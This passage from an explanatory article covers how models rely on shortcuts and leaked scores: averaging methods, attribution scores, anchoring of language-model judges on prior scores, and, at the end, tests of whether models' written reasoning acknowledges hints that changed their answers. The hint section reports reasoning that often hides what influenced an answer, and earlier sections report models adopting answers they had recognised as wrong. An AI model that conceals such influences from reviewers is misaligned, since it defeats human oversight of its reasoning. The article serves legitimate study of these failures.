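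For an applicant with favourable evidence, the college's best model gives a 97.8% chance of admission if the rating is favourable and 10.9% if it is unfavourable. Averaging the two with equal weights gives 54.4%, whatever the actual rating. For an applicant with unfavourable evidence, the average is 45.6%. The averaged model bases its decisions on the file and is right 70% of the time, but its probabilities are too close to 50%.

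The best weights are the probabilities of each shortcut value given the rest of the input. Among applicants with favourable evidence, 68% have a favourable rating, and

$$0.68\times0.978+0.32\times0.109=0.70,$$

which is the correct chance of admission given the file alone. Matton and colleagues prove that these weights are optimal under their assumptions. They also prove that any fixed weights, such as equal ones, rank cases in the same order and so have the same AUROC.

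Both results assume that the analyst knows the shortcut and all its values, that the editor changes only the shortcut, and that the edited texts could have occurred in the training data. They also assume that the model has learned the correct probabilities from its training data and that only the link between the shortcut and the label changes when the model is used. The shortcut and the other evidence must be independent given the label, as the rating and the file are at the college.

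The best weights depend on the training data, which a model's users rarely have. The researchers therefore estimated the weights from the probability that the language model assigned to each edited text. This works only if those probabilities reflect the same training data as the model's predictions and if the edits are equally natural. The researchers used three checks on unlabelled cases to choose between the estimated weights and equal ones.

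In one experiment, models graded solutions to maths problems, and the shortcut was a sentence at the end giving the user's opinion of the solution. In another, models decided whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut was the person's gender. The researchers trained six models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on data in which the shortcut strongly predicted the label, then tested them with that link reversed and with it unchanged. They also tested the models before this training. The table gives the average AUROC, using the version of training in which models learned to predict the whole text.

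| Task | Link reversed: ordinary | Link reversed: averaged | Link unchanged: ordinary | Link unchanged: averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, trained on the shortcut | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Occupation, trained on the shortcut | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Maths, no extra training | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Occupation, no extra training | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

An AUROC of 0.06 means the models ranked almost every incorrect solution above the correct ones, because they followed the user's opinion. They did nearly the same without any training on the shortcut. Averaging removed most of the damage. When the link was reversed, averaging did about as well as models trained on data without the shortcut, which scored 0.69 on maths and 0.94 on occupation. When those comparison models learned to predict only the answer, they reached 0.79 on maths, well above the 0.68 from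 averaging.

Averaging makes predictions worse when the shortcut still works, as the columns with the link unchanged show. At the college, it would lower accuracy from 95% to 70%. That loss is reasonable if the college wants a second opinion on the file, but not if it only wants to predict the committee's decision.

Averaging with equal weights, like blanking the rating, can't recover evidence that the model never learned to use. At the second college, where the committee looks only at the rating, equal weights would give every applicant a 50% chance. The best weights would still give the correct 70% for applicants with favourable evidence, but all the information about the file would come from the weights, which are a guess at the rating the reader would have given.

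## Attribution scores, and how they fare when the shortcut is known

An edit tests one feature at a time, so the analyst has to choose which feature to edit. Attribution methods are attractive when nobody suspects a particular feature, because they score every feature of a case at once. Each score assigns part of the model's output to one feature. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) reports that researchers in clinical prediction still use attribution methods mainly to examine finished models.

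### Coefficients, gradients and Shapley values

The simplest scores are the coefficients of a linear model. The college's best model has log-odds of $2.944R+0.847E$, where $R$ is the rating and $E$ is the file evidence. But a coefficient depends on the feature's units. If readers scored applicants from 0 to 100, the rating's coefficient would be 0.059 per point. The file evidence would then look 14 times as important as the rating, although the model would make the same predictions.

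A neural network has no single coefficient for each feature, so analysts often use the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Gradients can also mislead, because they shrink as the model becomes more certain. For the predicted chance of admission $p$, the gradient is the coefficient multiplied by $p(1-p)$. The rating's gradient is 0.064 for an applicant with two favourable features and 0.287 for one with a favourable rating and unfavourable evidence, yet reversing the rating lowers the chance of admission by 86.9 points for both. Integrated Gradients, a common refinement, averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual case.

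Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. The analyst reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big].$$

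Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is a set of features already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only those features are known. The scores for a case add up to the model's output for that case minus its average output. SHAP is a widely used family of methods for estimating these scores.

To calculate $v(S)$, the analyst has to fill in the hidden features. *shapr* (2025), a Shapley value software package, distinguishes two ways to do this. Drawing the hidden features independently of the known ones gives marginal Shapley values, and drawing them given the known ones gives conditional Shapley values.

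### One applicant, several answers

For an applicant with a favourable rating and favourable evidence, the log-odds are 3.79. The average over all applicants is 0, so the attribution scores divide up a difference of 3.79.

If we draw the hidden feature independently, its expected value is 0. Revealing the rating then adds 2.944 and revealing the evidence adds 0.847, whichever comes first, so the rating gets 78% of the total and the evidence 22%.

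If the hidden feature is drawn given the other, each feature also gets credit for what it implies about its partner. Among applicants with a favourable rating, 68% have favourable evidence, so the expected value of $E$ is 0.36. The same holds the other way round:

$$v(\{R\})=2.944+0.36\times0.847=3.249,\qquad v(\{E\})=0.847+0.36\times2.944=1.907.$$

Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_R=\tfrac12\big[3.249+(3.791-1.907)\big]=2.57,\qquad \phi_E=\tfrac12\big[1.907+(3.791-3.249)\big]=1.22.$$

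The rating now gets 68% and the evidence 32%.

In the edit test, the rating alone determines the outcome in every case, so the 22% or 32% is not the share of cases determined by the evidence.

The shares also depend on which output the analyst divides. The table shows this for one applicant and one model, with the rating's share first and the evidence's second.

| Output | Hidden feature drawn independently | Hidden feature drawn given the other |
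|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 78% / 22% | 68% / 32% |
| Chance of admission | 91% / 9% | 76% / 24% |
| Decision (+1 or −1) | 100% / 0% | 82% / 18% |

Only one of the six splits agrees with the edit test. The other five are calculated correctly, but a percentage is hard to interpret unless the report names the output and the method used to fill in hidden features.

### Shared credit

At the second college, where the committee looks only at the rating, the best model gives the evidence in the file no weight. Conditional Shapley values still assign the evidence 22% of the log-odds for an applicant with two favourable features, because the evidence helps to predict the rating. Marginal Shapley values assign the same share to the evidence at the first college, where the model does use it.

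Marginal values are better for measuring reliance. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) explains that they always give zero to a feature the model does not use, while conditional values may not. Like shuffling, however, marginal values can require the model's output for impossible cases, and *shapr* warns that this output has little practical relevance.

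Copies of a column divide the credit further. Suppose the first college stores the rating twice and its model uses only the first copy. Marginal values give the copies 2.944 and 0. Conditional values give each copy 1.40 and lower the evidence's score from 1.22 to 1.00, although the model has not changed. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes how Shapley scores that measure predictive performance also spread shared information among redundant variables. An analyst should therefore add up the scores of all columns that record the same verdict, or treat them as one player.

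A high score does not show that a feature is leaked. The national weather service's frost forecast is a legitimate input, and it would get most of the attribution in a good frost model. A feature can also score highly when it is unrelated to the label. Suppose half of the college's readers mark everyone ten points too high, and the college assigns readers to applicants at random. A column identifying the generous readers does not predict on its own who gets in, but a good model would use it to subtract ten points from the scores they gave. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) cites several studies in which common methods gave suppressors importance. Such a score is correct as a measure of reliance, because the model does use the column, and is wrong only if it is taken as evidence that the column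 itself predicts the label.

A low score for one applicant is weak evidence too. In a linear model with marginal values, a feature's score is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average. An applicant with an exactly average rating therefore gets a score of zero for it, even from a model that copies ratings. For this reason, analysts usually average the absolute values of the scores over many cases.

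### Planted shortcuts: the first tests

The admissions model is simple enough to check by hand. For a neural network, researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and see whether an attribution method reveals it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations would alert users to a shortcut they did not suspect. They trained image networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To create the shortcut, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class in each altered training set.

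To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images the model had placed in other classes and measured the fraction that moved into the marked class, a one-way flip rate. Models with a rate above 0.85 were classed as relying on the shortcut, and those below 0.1 as normal.

They then used a measure of visual similarity to compare heatmaps, which show the attribution score of each pixel. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. These are the averages for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. SmoothGrad and Guided Backprop are two further gradient methods.

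| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, against the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, against the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model against normal model, on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows the easy case, in which the analyst already suspects the tag and examines tagged images. The second row shows false alarms, in which the heatmaps partly highlighted the tag even though the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, gradient maps from normal models matched the tag slightly better (0.76) than those from models that relied on it (0.71).

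The last row represents an analyst who does not suspect a tag and has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods could not reveal the shortcut here. Most of the similarities in that row are weak, so the two kinds of model did produce different maps. But an analyst with one model has no normal model to compare it with, and nothing in an untagged image points to a tag. When the signal was a blurred background, the methods were unreliable even if the analyst knew about it.

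The team also tested two other kinds of explanation: TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to concepts that the user names, and a list of the training images that most influenced a prediction. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate dog-breed models from 1 to 5 for deployment. Participants who were not warned about possible shortcuts did not clearly reject the shortcut models, giving them a median of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. Among those who were warned, only the TCAV group clearly rejected the models, with a median of 2.

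In a reply published the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected that the similarity measures were hard to interpret. In a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure used in the first row of the table, while ideal heatmaps scored 1.000.

They replaced the human user with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart using explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. With heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, its accuracy was 0.72 to 0.83 on pictures of flat shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on pictures of solid ones, where chance is 0.5. On the solid shapes, its accuracy was at least 0.98 even for images that did not contain the signal and came from classes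 that never had it.

The two results are compatible. As Cardozo and colleagues point out, heatmaps can contain plenty of information about a shortcut in a form that people cannot see. Their classifier could use that information only because they had trained it on 140 models whose reliance on the shortcut they already knew. An auditor who does not suspect a hospital tag could not build such a training set.

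### Newer tests

Those experiments are four years old, and later ones better separate the effect of the model from the effect of the image. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, put a translucent watermark on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs. Networks trained on these reached an AUROC of 0.92 on similar photographs but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals, so they had relied on it. A second group was trained with the watermark on half of each animal's photographs, which made it useless as a cue, and a third was trained without watermarks.

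One study applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a gradient version of SHAP, to the same test photographs with and without a watermark. When the watermark was present, its area received about twice the average importance, whether the network had learned it as a useful cue, seen it as a useless one, or never seen it in training. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, while whether a network had learned it as useful or seen it as useless explained only 2% to 3%. The importance was highest for networks that had never seen a watermark in training. A simple edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced similar maps.

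Clark and colleagues then stored the same photographs with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures looked the same, but the watermark now lowered the importance that gradient SHAP gave to its area. One likely reason is that many methods multiply a pixel's effect by its distance from a reference value, so changing the numbers changes the score. A rating in a table is less affected. Rescaling it from ±1 to 0–100 leaves its marginal Shapley value at 2.944, because hidden values are filled in from real applicants instead of a fixed reference.

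In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted rare shortcuts in classifiers that use both an image and a text. In one data set, a hospital marker on 6% of chest X-rays indicated an abnormal result. They flagged a case if its attributions differed from the model's usual pattern, and measured how well this separated cases that followed the marker from clean ones. The AUROC was 0.655 for KernelSHAP, a standard way of estimating Shapley values, and 0.460 for gradients multiplied by the input.

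The paper's own method reached 1.000. It generates an edited image and an edited text that together change the prediction, restores each original in turn, and divides the change in log-odds between the image, the text and their interaction. The text received 72% of the attribution on average when the marker was absent, and the image received 78% when it was present. In one example, removing the marker changed the prediction from abnormal to normal, while editing only the text did not.

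The perfect score comes from at most ten X-ray cases per group. InterSHAP, an earlier method that also separates image, text and interaction, got the same score, so the generated edits may not explain the improvement. The edits do show the analyst which part of the image to examine. The approach would probably miss a leaked rating, because it looks for unusual cases and the rating is in every file. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may go undetected.

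Attribution scores are also poor at locating missing evidence. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored features inside a language model using pairs of texts that differed in one known way. The AUROC was 0.792 for locating inserted emotional wording but only 0.520, close to chance, for locating deleted wording. They conclude that agreement between attribution methods should not replace tests that change the features.

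Some results are more favourable. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises heatmaps by the objects and regions they cover, and reports that this detects shortcuts even when only a small fraction of images contain them. In *Hide and Seek* (2026), researchers made a shortcut steadily more common in training. One method's scores for the genuine concepts fell along with the model's accuracy on clean images, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two data sets. None of the three variants of another method tracked the change reliably on both data sets.

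### OSCAR: comparing three models

If the image has a large effect on a heatmap, one remedy is to compare several models on the same images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called OSCAR. The paper studies whether models that predict hair colour or disease rely on signs of a person's sex.

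OSCAR uses the model under test, a baseline model trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and a third model trained to predict sex. It divides each heatmap into regions, ranks the regions by average attribution, and takes each region's median rank across all test images. Each model then has one profile of which regions matter most. The main measure is a partial correlation,

$$\rho=\text{corr}(e_{\text{test}},e_{\text{sex}}),$$

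where $e_{\text{test}}$ and $e_{\text{sex}}$ are the parts of the two profiles that the baseline's profile cannot predict. A high value means that the tested model departs from the baseline towards the regions used to predict sex.

The team trained the tested models on heavily skewed data. For hair colour, 9,950 of the 10,000 training photographs showed blond women or non-blond men. The table gives the partial correlations for several ways of dividing the images. It also gives the lowest accuracy for any combination of sex and label, before and after the researchers used OSCAR's maps to reduce the influence of the suspect regions inside the model.

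| Task and network | Partial correlation | Worst-group accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, ResNet50 | 0.96–0.97 | 20.8% | 74.8% |
| Blond hair, InceptionV3 | 0.85–0.86 | 17.2% | 38.0% |
| Fluid around the lungs, ResNet50 | 0.90–0.92 | 25.9% | 30.3% |
| Fluid around the lungs, InceptionV3 | 0.76–0.80 | 34.6% | 33.4% |
| Alzheimer's disease, ResNet50 | 0.89 | – | – |

When the researchers raised the share of counterexamples, such as blond men, from 0.5% to 40% of the training data, the partial correlations fell close to zero for chest X-rays and below zero for hair colour. This is better evidence than the high values alone because it shows that the measure responds to the strength of the shortcut. Shifting the maps to the wrong places removed the benefit for the first model in the table, leaving its worst-group accuracy at 21% on average.

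Testing whether the models' internal activations encode sex would not have revealed this difference. For hair colour with ResNet50, a simple classifier predicted a person's sex from the activations with an AUROC of 0.982 in the skewed model and 0.972 in the balanced one, although only the skewed model relied heavily on sex.

OSCAR's success is consistent with the watermark experiment. Bright or sharp-edged regions should affect all three models' heatmaps in similar ways, and the partial correlation removes much of what the tested model shares with the baseline. OSCAR also used a different attribution method, Grad-CAM, which uses a late layer of the network and produces coarser maps.

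OSCAR tests for a shortcut that the auditor already suspects. It needs a label for the suspected attribute, enough balanced data to train two more models, and images aligned so that a region means the same thing in each. An auditor with those labels can also measure worst-group accuracy directly, much as the college can score the applicants whose ratings were wrong. OSCAR adds the location of the shortcut, which is useful for an X-ray but unnecessary when the shortcut is a rating in its own column.

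### When the explanation gives away the label

People usually see only the few features with the highest attribution scores, and that selection can itself reveal the label. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) also calls this label leakage, although the leak is in the explanation rather than the data.

Most popular methods, including SHAP and Grad-CAM, explain one chosen outcome and give low scores to features that count against it. In an example from the research, a discharge summary containing the phrase "pt denies chest pain" implies a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital. If the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

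The college's model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an analyst explains each past decision by showing only the feature that best supports its true label. For a rejected applicant with a favourable rating and unfavourable evidence, the analyst shows only the evidence. Someone who sees that feature alone would estimate a 70% chance of rejection, but the chance given the full file is 10.9%. Across all applicants, predictions from the displayed feature would be right 98.5% of the time, compared with 95% from both features together. The extra accuracy comes from the analyst's use of the true label to choose which feature to show.

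Jethani and colleagues found the same pattern with heart recordings, photographs of the retina and discharge summaries. With many of the seven methods of this kind, a few top features seemed to predict the true label better than the whole input did. Imperfect estimates could explain some of this gap, but the gap was much smaller for methods that cannot leak the label on average.

Explaining the model's predicted outcome avoids using the true label, but it can still make the prediction look too certain. If a model gives a patient a 52% chance of dying, highlighting only the passages that support death hides nearly half of the picture. The researchers' alternative, SHAP-KL, values a set of features by how closely the probabilities based on it match those based on the whole input:

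$$v(S)=-D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x_S)\big).$$

Here $x_S$ is the input with only the features in $S$ visible, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. When the other methods explained the predicted outcome, methods of this type did better on average on two of the three data sets, but not on discharge summaries. Jethani and colleagues still find it useful to explain a single outcome if it is the same one for every case. An audit of the rating could therefore explain admission for all applicants and report both negative and positive scores.

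The choice of which features to show can leak information even when their values do not. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives an example with two independent features, each 0 or 1, and a label equal to their sum.

| First feature | Second feature | What the explanation shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | First feature is 1 | 2 |
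| 0 | 1 | Second feature is 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Second feature is 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

The explanation never shows more than one feature, but anyone who learns the pattern can always work out the sum. The paper proves that a selection is free of such leaks only if the probability of making it does not depend on the label or on any hidden value. Its method meets this condition by revealing features in steps, choosing each one using only the values already revealed.

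## Scores left in a language model's prompt

Most of the models tested so far learned from labelled cases to use a leaked feature. A language model given an application in its prompt may follow the rating simply because the prompt includes it, even though the model was never fitted to the college's past decisions.

This changes the audit, because there may be no training data to screen. How much the rating affects the answer depends on the model's general training. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) traced the effect of irrelevant numbers inside models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The internal pathways that mattered most differed between base models and versions further trained to follow instructions. But the remedy is simpler than for a model trained on the rating. A language model can work from a prompt without one, so the college can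 delete the rating without retraining the model.

Psychologists call the pull of a number or verdict on a later judgment anchoring. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Their estimates were 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

### Random scores shown to eight judges

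Companies often use a language model as a judge to score another model's texts. A text that scores too low goes back for revision, and the old score may still be in the prompt when the judge scores the revised text. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the old score affects the new one.

They used 20 texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. GPT-5.2 wrote them to be competent but not exceptional. Judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. The text stayed the same in all three conditions, and only the information around it changed:

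- The baseline prompt contained the task, the text and the scoring guide.
- The revision prompt also stated that the text was a revision.
- The prior-score prompt stated that it was a revision and gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score.

The researchers drew each prior score at random from 0 to just under 3.99, so it contained no information about the text, like the randomly assigned reader's marks in the short-story example. Any effect of the score therefore shows that the model relied on it even though it leaked nothing.

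Eight models judged every text 100 times in each condition at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's word choices are). Of the 192,000 attempted calls, 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the prior-score prompt with the baseline.

| Judge | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
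| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, though two only barely do. The last two changes in acceptance are within the margin of error. Acceptance depends on how many scores are near the cut-off as well as on how much the scores change, which is why Gemma-2-9B lost more acceptances than DeepSeek-R1 even though its scores changed much less.

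The effect was weakest for code reviews, with an average shift of −0.05, compared with −0.28 to −0.34 for the other kinds of text. Among the 60 combinations of judge and text with a baseline score between 3.0 and 4.5, 50 shifted downwards, and the average shift across all 60 was −0.23. The effect therefore did not arise only because some scores started near the top of the scale and had more room to fall.

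The intervals reflect how much the effect varied among the 20 texts. Repeating each call 100 times gives a precise average for each text but no information about other texts, so the 192,000 calls are weaker evidence than they may seem.

### Wrong labels in a real moderation system

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 cases from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. Human reviewers had labelled each case as compliant, drifting from its approved purpose, or prohibited. An older classifier had labelled 222 wrongly and 219 correctly.

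The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to judge the 222 incorrectly labeled cases again. It gave the correct answer in 48 cases (21.6%) when the prompt omitted the old label, but in only 25 (11.3%) when the prompt included it. Including the old label therefore reduced the number of corrections by 48%.

For the other 219 cases, the researchers planted a randomly chosen wrong label. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the planted label in 17 (10.18%) of the 167 cases it had judged correctly without a label. A few of those switches could be ordinary variation between runs, but such variation tends to cancel out in the model's overall agreement with the planted label, which also rose, from 11.4% to 18.7%.

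### Whether the number itself matters

The experiment shows that the whole block of prior-score information affects the judge, but it does not isolate the effect of the number. The prior-score prompt also included an attempt number and had a different layout from the revision prompt. Every prior score was below 4, which implied that someone had rejected the text, and the judges could not tell that the scores were random. A judge that marked the text down might have been responding to the implied rejection rather than moving its score towards the earlier one.

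The follow-up tests gave mixed results on whether the value of the prior score matters. On one creative text, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 at baseline, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with a prior score. Raising that prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference, as if only its presence mattered. On one of the summaries, however, each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by about 0.27. Kapetanovic and colleagues say that separating the causes would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the score.

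Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used a control of this kind on a different task. Models estimated 50 factual quantities after seeing a number 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low. The prompt attributed the number either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable source. The anchoring index compares the resulting estimates:

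$$AI=\frac{\ln(\text{estimate after high anchor})-\ln(\text{estimate after low anchor})}{\ln(\text{high anchor})-\ln(\text{low anchor})}.$$

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors did. For anchors described as random, the index was about 0.95 in Qwen3-8B but only 0.04 in gpt-oss-120b, and it was also small in the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

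A small anchoring index on factual questions is weak evidence that a model would ignore a score on an essay, because the model may already know the facts. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B on both general knowledge and invented quantities. The median index was exactly 0 for general knowledge and between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities, compared with about 0.49 in people. As the paper points out, the anchor was the only information about an invented quantity, so using it may have been rational. Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that anchoring weakens as a model's confidence rises, whether or not the model is right. A model can't recall a correct answer for an application, so the rating may largely determine how it judges a borderline file.

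### Instructions to reason or to ignore the score

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two changes to the prompt on GPT-4.1, using a single summary and the 219 moderation cases with planted labels. In one, they told the judge to assess each criterion step by step before scoring. In the other, they warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes.

| Instruction | Summary: score without → with prior score | Moderation: accuracy without → with planted label | Correct judgments switched to planted label |
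|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 → 3.82 | 76.3% → 68.5% | 10.2% |
| Reason step by step | 4.46 → 3.83 | 68.0% → 62.6% | 13.4% |
| Ignore the metadata | 4.50 → 4.04 | 74.4% → 74.4% | 4.3% |

On the summary, step-by-step reasoning strengthened the effect from −0.43 to −0.63, while the warning left it about the same, at −0.46. A developer who looked only at prompts containing a prior score could easily miss that the warning hadn't reduced the effect, because it raised the score on those prompts from 3.82 to 4.04, above the cut-off for acceptance. The warning raised the score on prompts without a prior score by about as much. With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer mattered, but its presence still lowered the result.

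The warning worked better on the moderation cases, where the planted label no longer reduced accuracy. But with the same warning, showing the old label still cut the correction rate on the older classifier's 222 errors from 29.7% to 22.5%. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, found that reasoning offers some protection against anchoring, though common countermeasures do not remove the effect.

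To follow an instruction to ignore information, a model has to work out what it would have answered without it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compared models' attempts to do this with their answers when the information was actually absent. They gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. Including these details shifted GPT-4.1's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 3.85, up or down. The shift grew to 4.64 when the model was told to ignore the details, and to 9.24 when it was asked what it would have decided without knowing them. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern.

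The instructions reduced the models' average preference for some groups, but they did not reproduce the answers that the models gave when they actually lacked the information. Showing the model a redacted version later in the same conversation also failed, but letting it send a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of itself worked. For a leftover score, the equivalent is to keep the score out of the judge's prompt, which Kapetanovic and colleagues also recommend where the workflow allows it.

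### How models weigh supplied evidence

Sometimes the prompt has to contain another source's answer, such as the output of a calculator or a search tool. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) measured how twelve models combine such answers with their own estimates, using more than ten million trials.

A typical question was $4\times28+15$, with a calculator reporting 137 instead of the correct 127. The researchers first recorded the probability $q(y\mid x)$ that the model gave to each answer $y$ to question $x$ without any help. They then showed it evidence $e$ proposing an answer $v$, and measured the new probabilities $p(y\mid x,e)$. They describe the change with the formula

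$$p(y\mid x,e)\propto q(y\mid x)^{1+a}\,e^{\phi_e(y)}.$$

The push $\phi_e(y)$ is zero for every answer except the proposed one. The exponent $1+a$ is the prior weight, which shows how much of its original opinion the model keeps. Taking logarithms gives a comparison between the proposed answer and any other:

$$\ln\frac{p(v\mid x,e)}{p(y\mid x,e)}=(1+a)\ln\frac{q(v\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+\phi_e(v).$$

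A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule has a prior weight of 1, meaning that they add new evidence to their old log-odds without shrinking them. The college's best model combines the file and the rating this way in $0.847E+2.944R$. Suppose a language model starts from the same log-odds of $0.847E$ and adds the same $2.944R$ for the rating, but has a prior weight of 0.4. Its log-odds are then $0.339E+2.944R$, so it follows the rating more closely even though the rating's coefficient is unchanged. For an applicant with a favourable rating, changing the file from unfavourable to favourable now raises the chance of admission by 3.3 percentage points, from 93.1% to 96.4%, instead of by 8.7.

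In the nine models that did the arithmetic tests, the prior weights were between 0.20 and 0.65. They were 0.30 to 0.85 when the answer was presented as a user's statement and 0.00 to 0.44 when it was presented as a tool's output. One small Gemma model reached a weight of zero, which means its original preference between the right and wrong answers had no influence. Across 51 combinations of model and subject outside arithmetic, the weights were between 0.13 and 0.69.

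The formula is an approximation, since some of the push spreads to other answers near the proposed one. The questions also have definite answers, so the weights may not carry over to judgments about applicants. The dependence on source still matters when formatting a prompt, because a rating presented as system output may count for more than the same rating in a reader's note. Even within a user's message, models accepted a wrong answer more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is".

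Kawada and Kellis also ran a control similar to the one missing from the judging experiment. They kept a number at the same place in the prompt but attributed it to an unrelated problem, which cut the rate at which a Llama model adopted the number from 85.7% to 33.1%. Most of the effect therefore came from the number being presented as a proposed answer, though the remaining 33.1% suggests that irrelevant numbers can matter too.

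A model may adopt an answer that it can tell is wrong. In one set of logic puzzles, a solution had to satisfy every condition on a list. When asked only to check faulty solutions, and allowed to show their work, eleven of twelve models rejected at least 90% of them. When asked to solve the puzzles with the faulty solutions in view, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected. A language model that assesses files well on their own therefore may not assess them when a rating is present.

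### Asking whether the model mentions the hint

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text always mentioned any score that affected the answer, a reviewer could detect the reliance by reading it. This would help wherever staff check a model's reasons, including in hiring, admissions and emergency triage.

The hint test measures how often the reasoning does mention it. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. One kind of hint is a block of metadata with the supposed answer key in it. The researcher keeps only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and counts how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint:

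$$\text{acknowledgment rate}=\frac{\text{switches whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}.$$

Chen and colleagues built on earlier work with biased prompts and applied this test to reasoning models in 2025. They reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In *Lie to Me* (March 2026), Young extended the test to twelve models with publicly available weights, from nine developers. The models answered 498 questions from two standard exams with six kinds of hint. The five kinds that added text to the prompt led the models to switch to the hinted answer 10,276 times.

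The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged each hint. One column is based on Claude Sonnet 4's judgments. The other is based on a search for telltale phrases, and a panel of three language models judged the cases where the search found nothing.

| Hint pointing to the wrong answer | Switches | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
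| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
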